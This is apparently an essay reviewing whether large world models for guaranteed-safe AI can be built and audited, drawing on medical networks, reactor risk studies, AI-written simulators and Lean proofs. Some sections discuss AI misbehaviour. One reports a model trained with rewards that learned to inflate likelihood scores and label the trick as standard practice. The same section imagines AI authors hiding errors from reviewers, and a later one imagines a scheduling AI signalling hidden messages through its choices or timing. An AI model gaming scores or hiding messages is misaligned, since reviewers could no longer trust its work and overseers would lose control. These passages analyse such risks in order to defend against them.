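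A list of facts, like QMR-DT's arrow from heart attack to smoking, is a poor guide to what happens when somebody acts. A silent detector is evidence against a fire, but a robot that silences the detector by removing its battery doesn't change the chance of a fire. A list that only records that silent detectors and the absence of fire often go together can't distinguish these cases. Cyc is better equipped because it has general rules as well as facts, and some of them describe what actions do. But the rules have no probabilities, so a verifier can't use them to determine whether a harmful effect has a chance of one in ten or one in a million.

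### When the readable part is small

The main benefit of a small readable part is that reviewers can concentrate on it. In NET-VISA, they can question the 0.1% allowance for unexpected locations or the assumption that events are independent without searching for them among 25,000 other numbers. The fitted part can still adapt to each station's noise in far more detail than an expert could specify.

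Reading the fitted part would also be feasible. At five minutes each, NET-VISA's 25,000 detection weights would take about 2,100 hours, or roughly one person-year. But reading them would accomplish very little, because a seismologist has no independent idea of what the seventh weight for one type of wave at one station should be, as a physician has of how often pneumonia causes a fever. This is a problem for Level 3 of guaranteed safe AI. Fitted numbers would have to be "fully audited" in some way other than reading, such as by examining the training data and testing the predictions.

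How well a model can be tested against data depends on how often the relevant events happen. NET-VISA's developers get about 110 new events a day to test it on. In CATS, the rate of fatal accidents is 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ per flight (one in 1.8 million flights), and its builders had no accidents left over for testing. A world model for AI safety would probably cover both common and rare events. Data could settle the probabilities of common events, such as how people usually respond to advice, but the probabilities of the worst outcomes would still depend mostly on the structure that people wrote and on their judgement.

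## Models written by AI and checked by machine

People wrote the structure of QMR-DT, the reactor models and NET-VISA. Language models can now write both the structure and the numbers, usually as a probabilistic program or a simulator, and software can check part of what they write. This could remove most of the work of building a model. How much it reduces the work of auditing one depends on which errors the software can catch.

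### From a description to a program

In 2023 Wong and colleagues used a language model to translate English sentences into a form that an existing probabilistic program could use. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, had the language model write the program too. The task was to answer questions about short stories of sports tournaments, such as how strong an athlete is and who will win the next canoe race. The system works in five steps:

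1. The language model turns each observation and question into code, using names such as "strength" that nothing defines yet.
2. It writes down in English what else might matter, for example that stronger athletes tend to row faster.
3. It lists the variables and which of them depend on which.
4. It writes a program that defines every variable. In one program, an energy drink multiplies an athlete's pulling strength by 1.3.
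5. Ordinary software runs the program many times, keeps the runs that match the observations, and reads the answers from those runs.

The language model also scores several candidates in the early steps and passes the best one to the next step. The only test of the finished program is whether it runs and returns results. Nobody measured the effect of energy drinks, so the 1.3 is the language model's guess.

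Wong and colleagues compared the programs' answers with those of 178 people in three experiments. The programs' answers generally matched the participants' about as closely as one half of the participants matched the other. They were also closer to people's judgements than the same language model's direct answers were, especially after other people had added unexpected details to the stories. This is good evidence that the programs reason as people do, but it doesn't show that their answers about canoe races are right.

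The programs were small, and the researchers read some of them. In one case the English description made the winner depend on the rowers' average speed, but the code didn't always take an average. Many programs also failed to carry a shoulder injury forward to later matches until the researchers supplied extra code for reasoning about time. A reader can find such mistakes by comparing the description with the code, which is an advantage over a neural network.

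Writing a new model for each question also avoids having to put everything relevant into one model. But then experts have no single world model to audit before use, so they would have to review each model as it was written or audit the system that writes them.

### From observations to a simulator

A language model can also infer rules from watching. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, gave one less than a minute of play from Montezuma's Revenge, an old Atari game. It wrote many small programs, each covering one regularity, such as that touching a skull kills the player. A fitting procedure then gave each program a weight and dropped those with very low weights. The prediction combines the rest:

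P(next state) ∝ Π pᵢ(next state)^wᵢ, over the programs i.

Suppose the player can only move left or stand still. One program gives "left" a probability of 0.9 and has weight 1, and another gives it 0.1 and has weight 0.5. "Left" then scores 0.9 × 0.1^0.5 = 0.285 and "still" scores 0.1 × 0.9^0.5 = 0.095, so the probability of "left" is 0.285/0.380, or 75%. Each program is easy to read, but a reviewer can't tell what the model predicts without knowing all the programs that apply and their weights.

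PoE-World's model had more than 4,000 lines of code. WorldCoder, an earlier method that writes one program for the whole game, produced a program of fewer than 100 lines in which the player could fly. On 1,000 random frames, PoE-World predicted the whole next state correctly 31% of the time, compared with 10% for WorldCoder. For single attributes of moving objects, the figures were 76% and 58%. A planner using PoE-World's model succeeded in five of nine attempts at the game.

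A model can thus be useful for planning while getting most frames at least slightly wrong, but a safety proof needs more than that. PoE-World's programs tended to allow more futures than the game does, so the system also learned rules that exclude impossible scenes. Without those rules, the planner succeeded in only two of nine attempts. But if such a rule wrongly excluded a dangerous future, the model would no longer be an over-approximation, and a proof based on it could miss the danger.

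The paper describes no one reading the code except its own authors, who checked which laws of the game the code had captured. At five minutes a line, auditing all the code for this one video game would take about 333 hours.

By 2026 AI agents were maintaining such models on their own. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) tested one such agent on 25 small games whose rules the player has to discover. The agent writes a simulator in Python, checks it against everything it has observed, simplifies it, and uses it to plan before acting. In May the agent fully solved 15 of the games with GPT-5.5 and eight with the slightly older GPT-5.4, so the language model accounted for much of the progress.

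Weaker language models still have trouble writing large world models. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), a small language model wrote exact simulators of simple worlds, but it failed when it had to put more than roughly eight interacting rules in one program. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, notes that world models written as code are easy to verify and reuse, but each covers only one environment.

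Plain-language explanations can help the AI author as well as human readers. The agents in *OPINE-World* (2026) predicted unseen play more accurately, on average, when they could keep their written hypotheses and explanations between revisions. An auditor would also want these notes, but would have to check that they match the code, because running the code doesn't test them.

### Programs that run but are wrong

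Games give an agent quick and exact feedback, so a wrong rule soon leads to a wrong prediction. When data are noisy, it is harder to tell whether a wrong prediction comes from a wrong model or from chance. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) reproduces the instructions for one method of revision. A language model receives several probabilistic programs, their scores and a plot of their predictions against the data, and suggests what might explain the differences. It then revises the programs in a second call.

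*Calibration, Not Compilation* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested how often such programs are wrong. Nine language models each wrote 45 programs from short descriptions of a dataset. Of the programs that ran, between 15% and 47% were statistically wrong, depending on the language model. A common mistake was choosing a distribution that allows too little variation.

For example, suppose a factory has four accidents a month on average. A Poisson distribution, the standard choice for counts, gives a 0.09% chance of 12 or more in a month. If the accidents come in clusters and the variance is 20 instead of the Poisson's 4, a negative binomial distribution with the same average gives 6.9%, about 75 times as much. The two programs might differ by one word, and a reviewer who hasn't seen the data has no reason to object to either.

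Simple software tests caught none of the faulty programs because they checked only that a program ran and returned numbers of the right shape. Worse, good test results made the language models less likely to correct a faulty program. The researchers compared six kinds of feedback on 98 faulty programs written by the seven more capable language models.

| Feedback to the language model | Faulty programs repaired |
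|---|---|
| "All tests pass" | 36% |
| A warning that the program may be wrong | 46% |
| Test results and a summary of the data | 46% |
| A general checklist for statistical models | 63% |
| A review by another language model | 71% |
| Diagnostics showing how the predictions miss the data | 84% |

The diagnostics don't need human readers, which makes them attractive for large models. But in a separate test with 200 planted errors, they caught only 62% to 78% of the errors when they had no correct program for comparison. The tasks were also small and standard, and some of the language models are now old.

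Xu and colleagues point out that two programs can make the same predictions from different causes. One program might first draw whether a person smokes and then whether that person has a heart attack, while another draws them in the reverse order, like QMR-DT's misleading arrow from heart attack to smoking. With suitable numbers,

P(smoking) × P(heart attack | smoking) = P(heart attack) × P(smoking | heart attack).

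No comparison with ordinary observations can then separate the programs. An auditor still has to read the structure or ask for an experiment.

AI authors can also leave things out. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (2026) treats the search for a model as Bayesian inference over programs, much as Scientist AI's ideal reasoner does. The search takes a lot of computation because it has to simulate every candidate repeatedly. It is also limited by the language model's ability to propose relevant structures, and weighing the candidates more carefully won't help if the language model never proposes the right one.

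### What a proof checker does

A proof checker can settle some questions. A formal proof is a series of steps that each apply a rule from a short fixed list. One rule, for instance, allows the step from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". A small program called the kernel checks whether every step follows a rule. Checking a longer proof takes more computing time, but nobody has to read the proof. Readers still need to trust the kernel and understand what the theorem states, including the definitions it uses.

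The operating-system kernel seL4 is the classic example of how much work machine-checked proofs took when people wrote them. (It is unrelated to the kernel of a proof checker.) Klein and colleagues report in *seL4* (2009) that the proof has about 200,000 lines for about 8,700 lines of C code, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code. The proof took about 20 person-years, including work on reusable tools. That is about as much labour as went into QMR's knowledge base.

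The formal description of what seL4 should do had about 4,900 lines, more than half as many as the code, and people still had to judge whether it was right. The original proof also assumed that the compiler, the hardware and the start-up code worked correctly. These assumptions are a small world model, and the checker couldn't test them.

AI has made proofs far cheaper to produce. In August 2026 OpenAI announced new results on ten open mathematics problems, with a proof of each in Lean, a widely used proof checker. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes the company's estimate that finding all ten solutions would cost about $2,000 at an existing model's prices. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026)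 reports that the company formalised its results fully in Lean. But only about 45% of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI posted in October had checkable code, according to the Xena Project's post *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

Such progress could make it practical to verify an AI system against a world model. Proof checking would remove the calculation errors that Epstein and Rauzy found in reactor software, or at least put a proven limit on them. But a checker confirms only that a conclusion follows from the model. Someone still has to compare the model with actual kitchens to find the missing arrow from burnt toast to fire.

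### Proving the wrong statement

Even in mathematics, a machine-checked theorem may differ from the intended one. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) illustrates this with the rule that √(ab) is at most (a + b)/2 for any non-negative numbers a and b. If an AI writes the condition as "a and b are at least 1", the proof checker Lean will accept a correct proof of this weaker statement. Lean also defines the square root of a negative number as zero, so a careless statement may cover cases that its author never considered.

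An audit covered ten groups of proofs from a project on multiplying very large whole numbers faster. The project's platform marked five groups as proved. Three of these established the full claim, while two covered only special cases with fixed numbers. In a separate session, a language model working on an open problem produced 21 theorems that Lean accepted, but none was part of a proof of the target statement.

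Software specifications written by language models have similar errors. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested how well three language models write specifications for buggy programs. Only about a third to a half of the specifications with valid syntax were correct.

Specifications can also contradict each other. In *Vero* (2026), an AI auditor proved that no program could satisfy two of a function's specifications at once. A contradiction in a world model would be much worse, because in standard logic anything follows from contradictory premises. If one module set the probability of fire at 1% and another at 2%, a verifier could prove that any system was safe. Checking for consistency, which Ammann proposes for fields where correctness is unattainable, would at least protect against this.

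Many important statements are also hard to write formally. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, looked at 207 recent papers from a leading journal and took ten months to write the main theorems of 50 in Lean, mostly the easiest. They judged that 30 of the papers relied on concepts that would take a major research project to define in Lean. Mathematicians already agree on what those concepts mean, whereas there is no such agreement about "harm to users".

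### AI help for human reviewers

ARIA's programme now expects the same division of work. As proofs get larger, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". She wants tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and point them to the decisions that most need review. Other tools would help people formalise their goals and unstated knowledge, or record where each choice came from. A monitor would compare new observations with the world model while the system runs, to help people find some errors the audit missed. These are aims, and she reports no results yet.

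Other researchers have built similar tools. In *claimcheck*, Amster and Baker (2026) have one language model translate a formal specification back into English without seeing the original requirement. A second model then judges whether the translation matches the requirement in meaning. *EconCSLib* (2026), a project to formalise economics papers, shows a human reviewer the original statement, the Lean version and a similar back-translation side by side. It describes this comparison as the main bottleneck and the most common source of errors. For example, some Lean versions assumed a result that the original paper had proved.

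The best evidence that AI audits can help comes from Browning and colleagues. Their team, which included experts in Lean and several fields of mathematics, reviewed all 50 of its statements in depth before running three audits with AI models. The audits found mistakes the team had made in 11 statements (22%). They also found that the published theorems behind seven others lacked a condition, usually a trivial one. The team checked each finding and corrected its own mistakes before release, and nobody had reported any more mistakes by October.

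AI reviewers have found mistakes in other people's work too. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), AI agents audited a collection of programs with formal specifications and flagged 80 of its reference entries. The collection's authors reviewed and accepted every finding.

These results show that AI finds errors that experts miss, but they can't show how many errors both miss. *To Err Is Human* (2025) measured this by planting 90 mistakes in AI research papers, and its checker found 60% of them. People confirmed 263 (83%) of the 316 mistakes it flagged in unaltered papers. If a model with 40,000 links had 400 wrong ones, a checker with the same rates would flag about 290 links, of which 240 would be wrong. People could check the flagged links in a few days, but 160 errors would remain. Newer AI models may well do better.

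A second AI reviewer may not add much, especially if it tends to miss the same errors as the first. *Vero* describes the value of another auditor as real but modest.

None of these studies compares reviewers with AI help to reviewers without it. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) compares the same people with and without an AI tool, but its seven students were writing specifications, not looking for errors in them. They successfully completed 85.7% of their tasks with the tool. The idea that ordinary reviewers would find more errors in a large world model with AI help is therefore still untested, though the results from mathematics make it plausible.

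### Authors who may not be honest

Past reviews mostly assumed that the builders were honest. Reviewers of reactor models rely on the plant's owner to show them where the evidence is, and QMR-DT's team openly listed the network's flaws. Honest builders make mistakes by accident, but an AI author might deliberately make errors that reviewers would miss, especially if training rewarded it for passing reviews.

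*Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* gives a small example of the problem. Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write probabilistic programs and rewarded it for programs that reported a good fit to the data. Within a few training steps, some programs inflated the reported score without fitting the data any better. The usual modelling languages allow this because their designers gave trusted users a lot of freedom. In some programs, the language model labelled the terms that inflated the score as standard statistical practice. The reward alone could produce this behaviour, without any intent to deceive.

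Random sampling gives weak protection against a deliberate error. If an author alters one important link out of 40,000, a sample of 300 has less than a 1% chance of including it. A spot check of the most influential links would be more likely to find it, but an author who could predict the reviewers' choices might hide the error elsewhere.

A proof checker doesn't depend on the author's honesty in this way. Dalrymple told ARIA that a proof checker's feedback is much harder for an AI to exploit than ordinary tests, because a proof has to cover every case. Karwowski and colleagues apply a similar idea to modelling languages, and prove that their restricted language rules out this kind of inflated score. However, only 62% of 1,163 published models fitted a practical version of the language with no changes or minor ones.

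Even the restricted language guarantees only that a program's score is a genuine probability of the data, so an author could still leave out a cause or enter a false number about a rare event. Ammann accepts that how much ARIA's programme can gain from AI depends partly on how aligned and reliable the AI systems are. That applies to AI reviewers as well as AI authors, because a dishonest reviewer could approve the error.

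## Whether the historical record applies to the proposals

Past models are a good guide to the proposals only if AI safety needs similar models and faces the same obstacles. The table lists the main past models, followed by what the proposals require.

| Model | Domain | Size | Labour | Review | Later findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMR-DT | Internal medicine, 534 diseases | 4,574 variables, 40,740 links | Over 20 person-years for the underlying knowledge base | Mainly output tests by its builders | 21 of 62 test diagnoses missing from at least one of two related knowledge bases |
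| *Reactor Safety Study* | Accidents at US commercial reactors | A report nearly a foot thick | Three years, millions of dollars | Seven reviewers for over a year | Calculations nobody could follow, serious errors, understated uncertainty |
| Later reactor models | One plant each | 21,730 basic events at Leibstadt | Over 10,000 pages of documentation at Leibstadt | In the US, five to eight reviewers for about two weeks, by sampling | The US regulator's own models missed 30% of significant precursors |
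| CATS | Airline accidents | About 1,400 variables, 5,000 arrows | Several institutes, 2005–2008 | Two reviews, one partly independent | No data left for an independent test |
| NET-VISA | Earthquakes and explosions | Four readable components, about 25,000 detection weights | Weights fitted from data | Evaluation by the treaty organisation's data centre | About 60% fewer missed events than the older system |
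| *E. coli* model | 43% of the bacterium's well-understood genes | 19,119 parameter values | Data from thousands of studies | Laboratory tests by its builders | Simulated cells at first grew far too slowly |
| Cyc | Common sense | Tens of millions of statements | Decades of work from 1984 | Graded samples of answers | Few, because most of it stayed private |
| **Guaranteed safe AI, Level 3** | All future effects relevant to the specification | Open | People, possibly with machine learning | Full audit by domain experts | Not built |
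| **ARIA thesis, 2024** | Ways an AI with a specific task may cause harm | Open | Experts with AI copilots | Audit by teams of humans | Main machine learning phase cancelled |
| **Scientist AI, 2025** | Any question a user may ask | Open, with a preference for short theories | Machine learning | Inspection, with no full audit required | Not built |

None of the historical models both covers a broad domain and has been read in full by outsiders. The *Reactor Safety Study* had the most thorough review, and even its reviewers often couldn't trace a number to its source.

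### Why the sizes don't form a trend

Medical networks grew about 300-fold in roughly five years, from 37 variables in the late 1980s to 11,406 in 1994. At that pace they would have reached a billion variables by about 2004, but DXplain, which is still in use, has about 8,800 diseases and findings.

The figures also count different things, namely diseases and findings in QMR-DT, basic events in reactor models and single statements in Cyc. Cyc has roughly a thousand times as many statements as the Leibstadt model has basic events, but this doesn't mean that Cyc describes a thousand times as much of the world or would take a thousand times as long to check.

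Even within one kind of model, the difficulty of an audit depends more on the model's breadth than on its length. Suppose a plant adds a second reactor identical to the first. Its risk model nearly doubles in length, but the reviewers already know how the pumps fail, so they can concentrate on what the two reactors share. Adding a model of how the nearby town would evacuate would take much less length but would probably be harder to audit, because the reviewers would need to know about traffic, weather and people's response to warnings, and about how each of these depends on the accident.

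### What follows from the lack of a precedent

A pessimist could argue that nobody is likely to fully audit a model with a very wide scope, because nobody ever has. The strength of this argument depends on how many people have tried. If each serious attempt had a 50% chance of success, five failures in a row would happen only about 3% of the time, so five failures would be good evidence that the true chance is lower. But if nobody had tried, there would be no successes whatever the chance, so the lack of a precedent would not be evidence either way.

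The record is closer to the second case. Reactor reviewers deliberately check only a sample, Cyc's owner kept most of it private, and QMR-DT's builders mainly tested its answers. The record therefore doesn't establish a maximum size for an audited model.

It is more worrying about omissions. Even narrow models had important ones, and a model with a wider scope has more places for them.

### Budgets and demand

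Past models may have stayed small because nobody would pay for larger ones. Few internists used diagnostic programs, and a reactor's owner has little reason to pay for a second full review after the regulator has accepted the first. A government that feared an AI catastrophe might spend far more.

The earlier estimate for auditing 40,000 links in 100 modules was about four person-years, at five minutes per link and an hour per pair of modules. At the same rates, 10,000 person-years would cover about 6,300 modules with 2.5 million links. A model 63 times larger would take about 2,400 times as much labour because reviewers would spend nearly all their time on pairs of modules. Skipping pairs that look unrelated would save most of that time, at the risk of missing unexpected connections.

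In an earlier plan, the Open Agency Architecture, Dalrymple proposed a very large project to build a formal model of the world with help from AI. The model would be good enough that safe behaviour in it would imply safe behaviour in reality, and people would verify the model line by line. Dalrymple expected the project to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

Critics doubted that any realistic budget would be enough. One critic, who had worked on quantum chemistry simulations for years, pointed out that such simulations can't even reliably predict whether a material will be a superconductor. Another wanted to see whether the plan could handle a robot factory. Supporters replied that the model would be a coarse, cautious description rather than an exact simulation. But after two years, a sympathetic observer complained that nobody had demonstrated the approach on a simple video game.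 Piriyakulkij and colleagues showed that AI can now write readable models of such games, but their system came without a safety proof.

Small budgets may well explain why past models aren't larger. But more money can't quickly produce independent experts, who were scarce even for reactors, and it helps little in finding causes that all the experts overlook.

### Narrow deployment

An AI system with one limited task needs a model only of what that task can affect. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that such a limited model won't help with the most important threats, because they involve people and other complex surroundings. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, where engineers formally verified properties of the software but not the physical landing. By one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of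 a Mars mission.

A commenter objected that Dickson was attacking a more ambitious proposal than the real one. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, which doesn't require predicting the effects of arbitrary DNA. The objection is partly right, but their paper also describes an AI that would put an upper limit on the risk from any given sequence.

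Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the paper, prefers a list of sequences that a biosafety board has approved. The proof then needs a model of the machine and the list but no model of disease, which shows how a narrow task can make a world model small. But the machine can't make anything new until the board approves it, so the board has to do the difficult biology.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) similarly argues that the approach suits fields that are scientifically well understood and not dominated by chaotic dynamics, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but not chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Ammann expects that many narrow applications could together cover a wide range of problems, and that securing critical infrastructure would limit the damage a rogue AI could do.

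Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where the original paper was drafted and turned down an offer of co-authorship. In a comment on Ammann's post, he complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when discussing feasibility, but about the need for guarantees on near-future AI when discussing importance. Another commenter asks what fraction of economically valuable work the approach would allow.

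The reactor record supports Ammann on feasibility, since engineers build and review a model for each plant. It also supports part of the complaint, because separate models don't automatically cover what happens between their domains. The original paper's examples also aren't all narrow. One is a medical AI that diagnoses patients and recommends treatments, with a world model of the human body and its environment. QMR-DT covered only part of the diagnosis and none of the treatment.

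An AI with a narrow task can also have wider effects. A capable AI that schedules power stations might hide a message to another AI in its choice of schedule. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that only one schedule meets the requirements. The AI can then only give that schedule or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit. If 1,024 schedules were acceptable, its choice could carry ten bits. With this proof requirement, the world model doesn't have to predict what a hidden message would do. However, one commenter notes that an AI might still signal through the time it takes to answer.

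A guarantee can also cover a shorter period. A monitor compares observations with the model's predictions and hands control to a simpler backup system if they diverge. In one design, the verifier only has to show that the backup could still recover after the next two steps. This works best when trouble appears early and people can reverse it, so it suits a drifting voltage, which an operator may have time to correct, better than a pathogen, which can't be recalled once it has escaped.

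### People who may do anything

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate, and say that such a model would itself amount to artificial general intelligence. They suggest a model that specifies what people might do without giving probabilities, which is called nondeterminism in formal methods. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe whichever of those things people do.

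A small example shows the cost. A driverless shuttle passes pedestrians who stand 1.5 metres from its path. The model lets them move in any direction at up to 2 metres a second, so one of them could reach the path in 0.75 seconds, and the specification requires the shuttle to have stopped by then. The shuttle takes 0.25 seconds to react and then slows by 5 metres a second every second. From a speed of v metres a second, it stops in

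0.25 + v/5 seconds.

The highest speed the verifier can approve is therefore 2.5 metres a second, or 9 km/h. A reviewer might reasonably object that people can run at 5 metres a second. At that pedestrian speed, the limit falls to 0.9 km/h. If the pedestrians stand half a metre from the path, the verifier cannot approve any movement by the shuttle, even at the original pedestrian speed of 2 metres a second.

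The guarantee is sound, but it is too weak to let the shuttle do its job. To allow a higher speed, someone has to assume that people rarely step in front of vehicles, and how rarely has to be estimated from evidence about people. Alternatively, the operator could build a fence, which would simplify the environment without requiring a more detailed model.

Physics limits how fast a pedestrian can move, but it is much harder to find a limit on what a person might do after reading a persuasive message. One commenter asked how anyone could produce a cautious model of human psychology. Another suggested assuming that people are safe from messages shorter than some number of bits, but conceded that nobody knows a good number.

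The same approach can apply to biology. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating the whole human body, with its 36 trillion cells. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Ammann replies that a cautious check needs much less. It would compare every protein the virus codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells, and clear the virus only if no pair could let it enter a cell.

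Ammann accepts that this check would also block some useful gene therapies, but even a low error rate could make it block nearly everything. Suppose there are 150,000 pairs to check, and the check wrongly flags one harmless pair in 10,000. A harmless virus would then trigger 15 false alarms on average. If the errors are independent, the virus would have about a one in three million chance of passing.

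Hatfield-Dodds is more pessimistic about the science, saying in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann agrees that the full scheme is too hard for current capabilities but expects AI to help. The check would also cover only infection. Dickson notes that somebody could do harm by inserting a sequence directly into human DNA, and a reviewer would have to notice that the model omits this.

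### Whether the world is like Go

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a description of how the world works can be far shorter than the machinery that answers questions about it. Go has nine rules, which fit on a page of code, but playing it well takes a large neural network. The equations of physics are also short, but predicting molecular properties from them takes computationally intensive simulations or large networks. The paper uses this argument mainly to explain why Scientist AI might need less real-world data. If the argument is right, it would also help auditors, who could concentrate on the short description.

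Medicine fits the argument in one sense. Each link in QMR-DT connects one of 534 diseases to one of 4,040 findings and has one of five scores, so storing it takes about 23 bits. All the links together would fit in about 120 kilobytes. A neural network with a trillion one-byte parameters is about eight million times larger.

But a file that is small for a computer can still take a person a long time to read. QMR-DT's list would fill more than 800 pages at 50 links a page, and an auditor would also have to compare each link with evidence about patients. The rules of Go don't need to be checked against evidence, because they define the game and are complete by definition.

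An auditor can't avoid this work by relying on physics alone. The paper explains that the equations of quantum physics take too much computation for large molecules, so a system with limited computing power would use the approximations of chemistry, and those of biology for still larger physical systems. Each approximation works only under certain conditions, which somebody has to check. INTERNIST-1's builders made a similar choice when they replaced a slow program that included physiology with simple disease profiles.

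Reactor safety looks even less like Go. The laws of physics can be stated briefly, but a model of a reactor also needs thousands of facts about the particular plant, such as which pumps share a battery. The paper also acknowledges that methods with a separate world model have done best in games and simulations, where the rules are given, and have generally been less successful where the system must learn the rules.

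Thane Ruthenis makes a more ambitious case for readable models in *Research Agenda* (2025), which proposes a world model with no AI agent attached. Ruthenis would compress a huge and varied dataset into the shortest possible description, measuring length in a language that people can read, such as Python. A neural network would be a long description because every parameter would add to its length. Ruthenis expects the shortest description to be a hierarchy of concepts, each simple to understand once the reader knows the ones before it.

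The main evidence is that people already understand the world this way. They think about an economy in terms of companies and a body in terms of organs, even though they can hold only a few things in mind at once. Ruthenis responds to the failures of earlier symbolic AI by arguing that searching directly through symbolic models is a bad way to learn, but that a better learning process might still produce a symbolic model.

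This answer is reasonable, so Cyc's history doesn't refute the plan. But people's understanding of the world is weak evidence that anyone can write it down in full. Very short programs are also often hard to read, and Ruthenis expects some trouble of this kind. One of the plan's three main subproblems was still almost untouched in 2025.

A critic objected that the plan would take too much human labour. Ruthenis replied that nearly all the work would be automatic and that readers could go straight to the modules they needed. Going straight to a module would help a scientist looking something up, but an auditor would still have to check how that module depends on the rest.

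### Dangerous plans and readable models

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The most worrying scenarios involve an AI that can make complicated plans and carry them out reliably, which would require it to predict the effects of its actions. They argue that if AI can become that dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible.

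A planner and a verifier need different kinds of accuracy. Suppose a model is reliable in 90 of 100 kinds of situation. A planner that can identify those 90 can stay within them and succeed every time. A verifier with the same model can't approve a system that might enter the other ten. It could require the system to avoid them, but that might rule out much of the useful work. A planner can also correct its mistakes along the way, so even a model with many small errors, like PoE-World's, can be useful for planning.

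An accurate model may also be unreadable, because the AI's knowledge of the world might exist only in its weights, as a strong Go network's judgement of a position does. People could ask the AI to write this knowledge down, but they would then depend on an AI they have reason to distrust. The argument therefore supports the claim that useful predictive models can exist, but not the claim that people could audit them.

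Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They argue that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to ensure that an AI meets a specification, then presumably no other method can ensure it either. This is a good answer to anyone who claims that another method can guarantee safety, but most critics don't claim that. Dickson would find claims about rough estimates of failure rates much more reasonable than claims of proof, and Hatfield-Dodds doubts that cautious models can be both sound and informative.

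Ammann argues that certainty and rough estimates are not the only options, because a proof can also show that the chance of a failure is at most 1% according to the model. That is true, but the 1% bound is only as reliable as the model.

### Explaining the neural network instead

Dalrymple and colleagues also consider extracting a readable policy from the AI system, meaning the rules by which it chooses its actions, and proving that the policy is safe. This might be easier if nobody can build a good enough world model, but it might be harder because a policy can be more complex than the world it acts in. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. Dalrymple and colleagues leave which approach is easier as an empirical question.

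Two leading teams have moved away from trying to explain networks in full. This was long the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team now focuses more on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is a concern that more capable models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes monitoring their internal activity more urgent. Google DeepMind's team had already described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

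*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) is optimistic about studying networks directly. It argues that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. Researchers had found almost no easily interpretable neurons in the last layer of one early image model. After ordinary changes to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, at least 99% were easy to interpret. This is encouraging, but a network's behaviour also depends on how its parts combine, so understanding each neuron is a little like approving each link in QMR-DT.

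The two teams' change of direction doesn't make a readable world model more likely to succeed. Researchers who study a network can run it on millions of inputs and change its parts to see what happens, whereas nobody has yet built a world model with the scope that the proposals need. But even a complete explanation of a network would only show what the AI expects its actions to do, and people would still have to check those expectations against evidence about the world.
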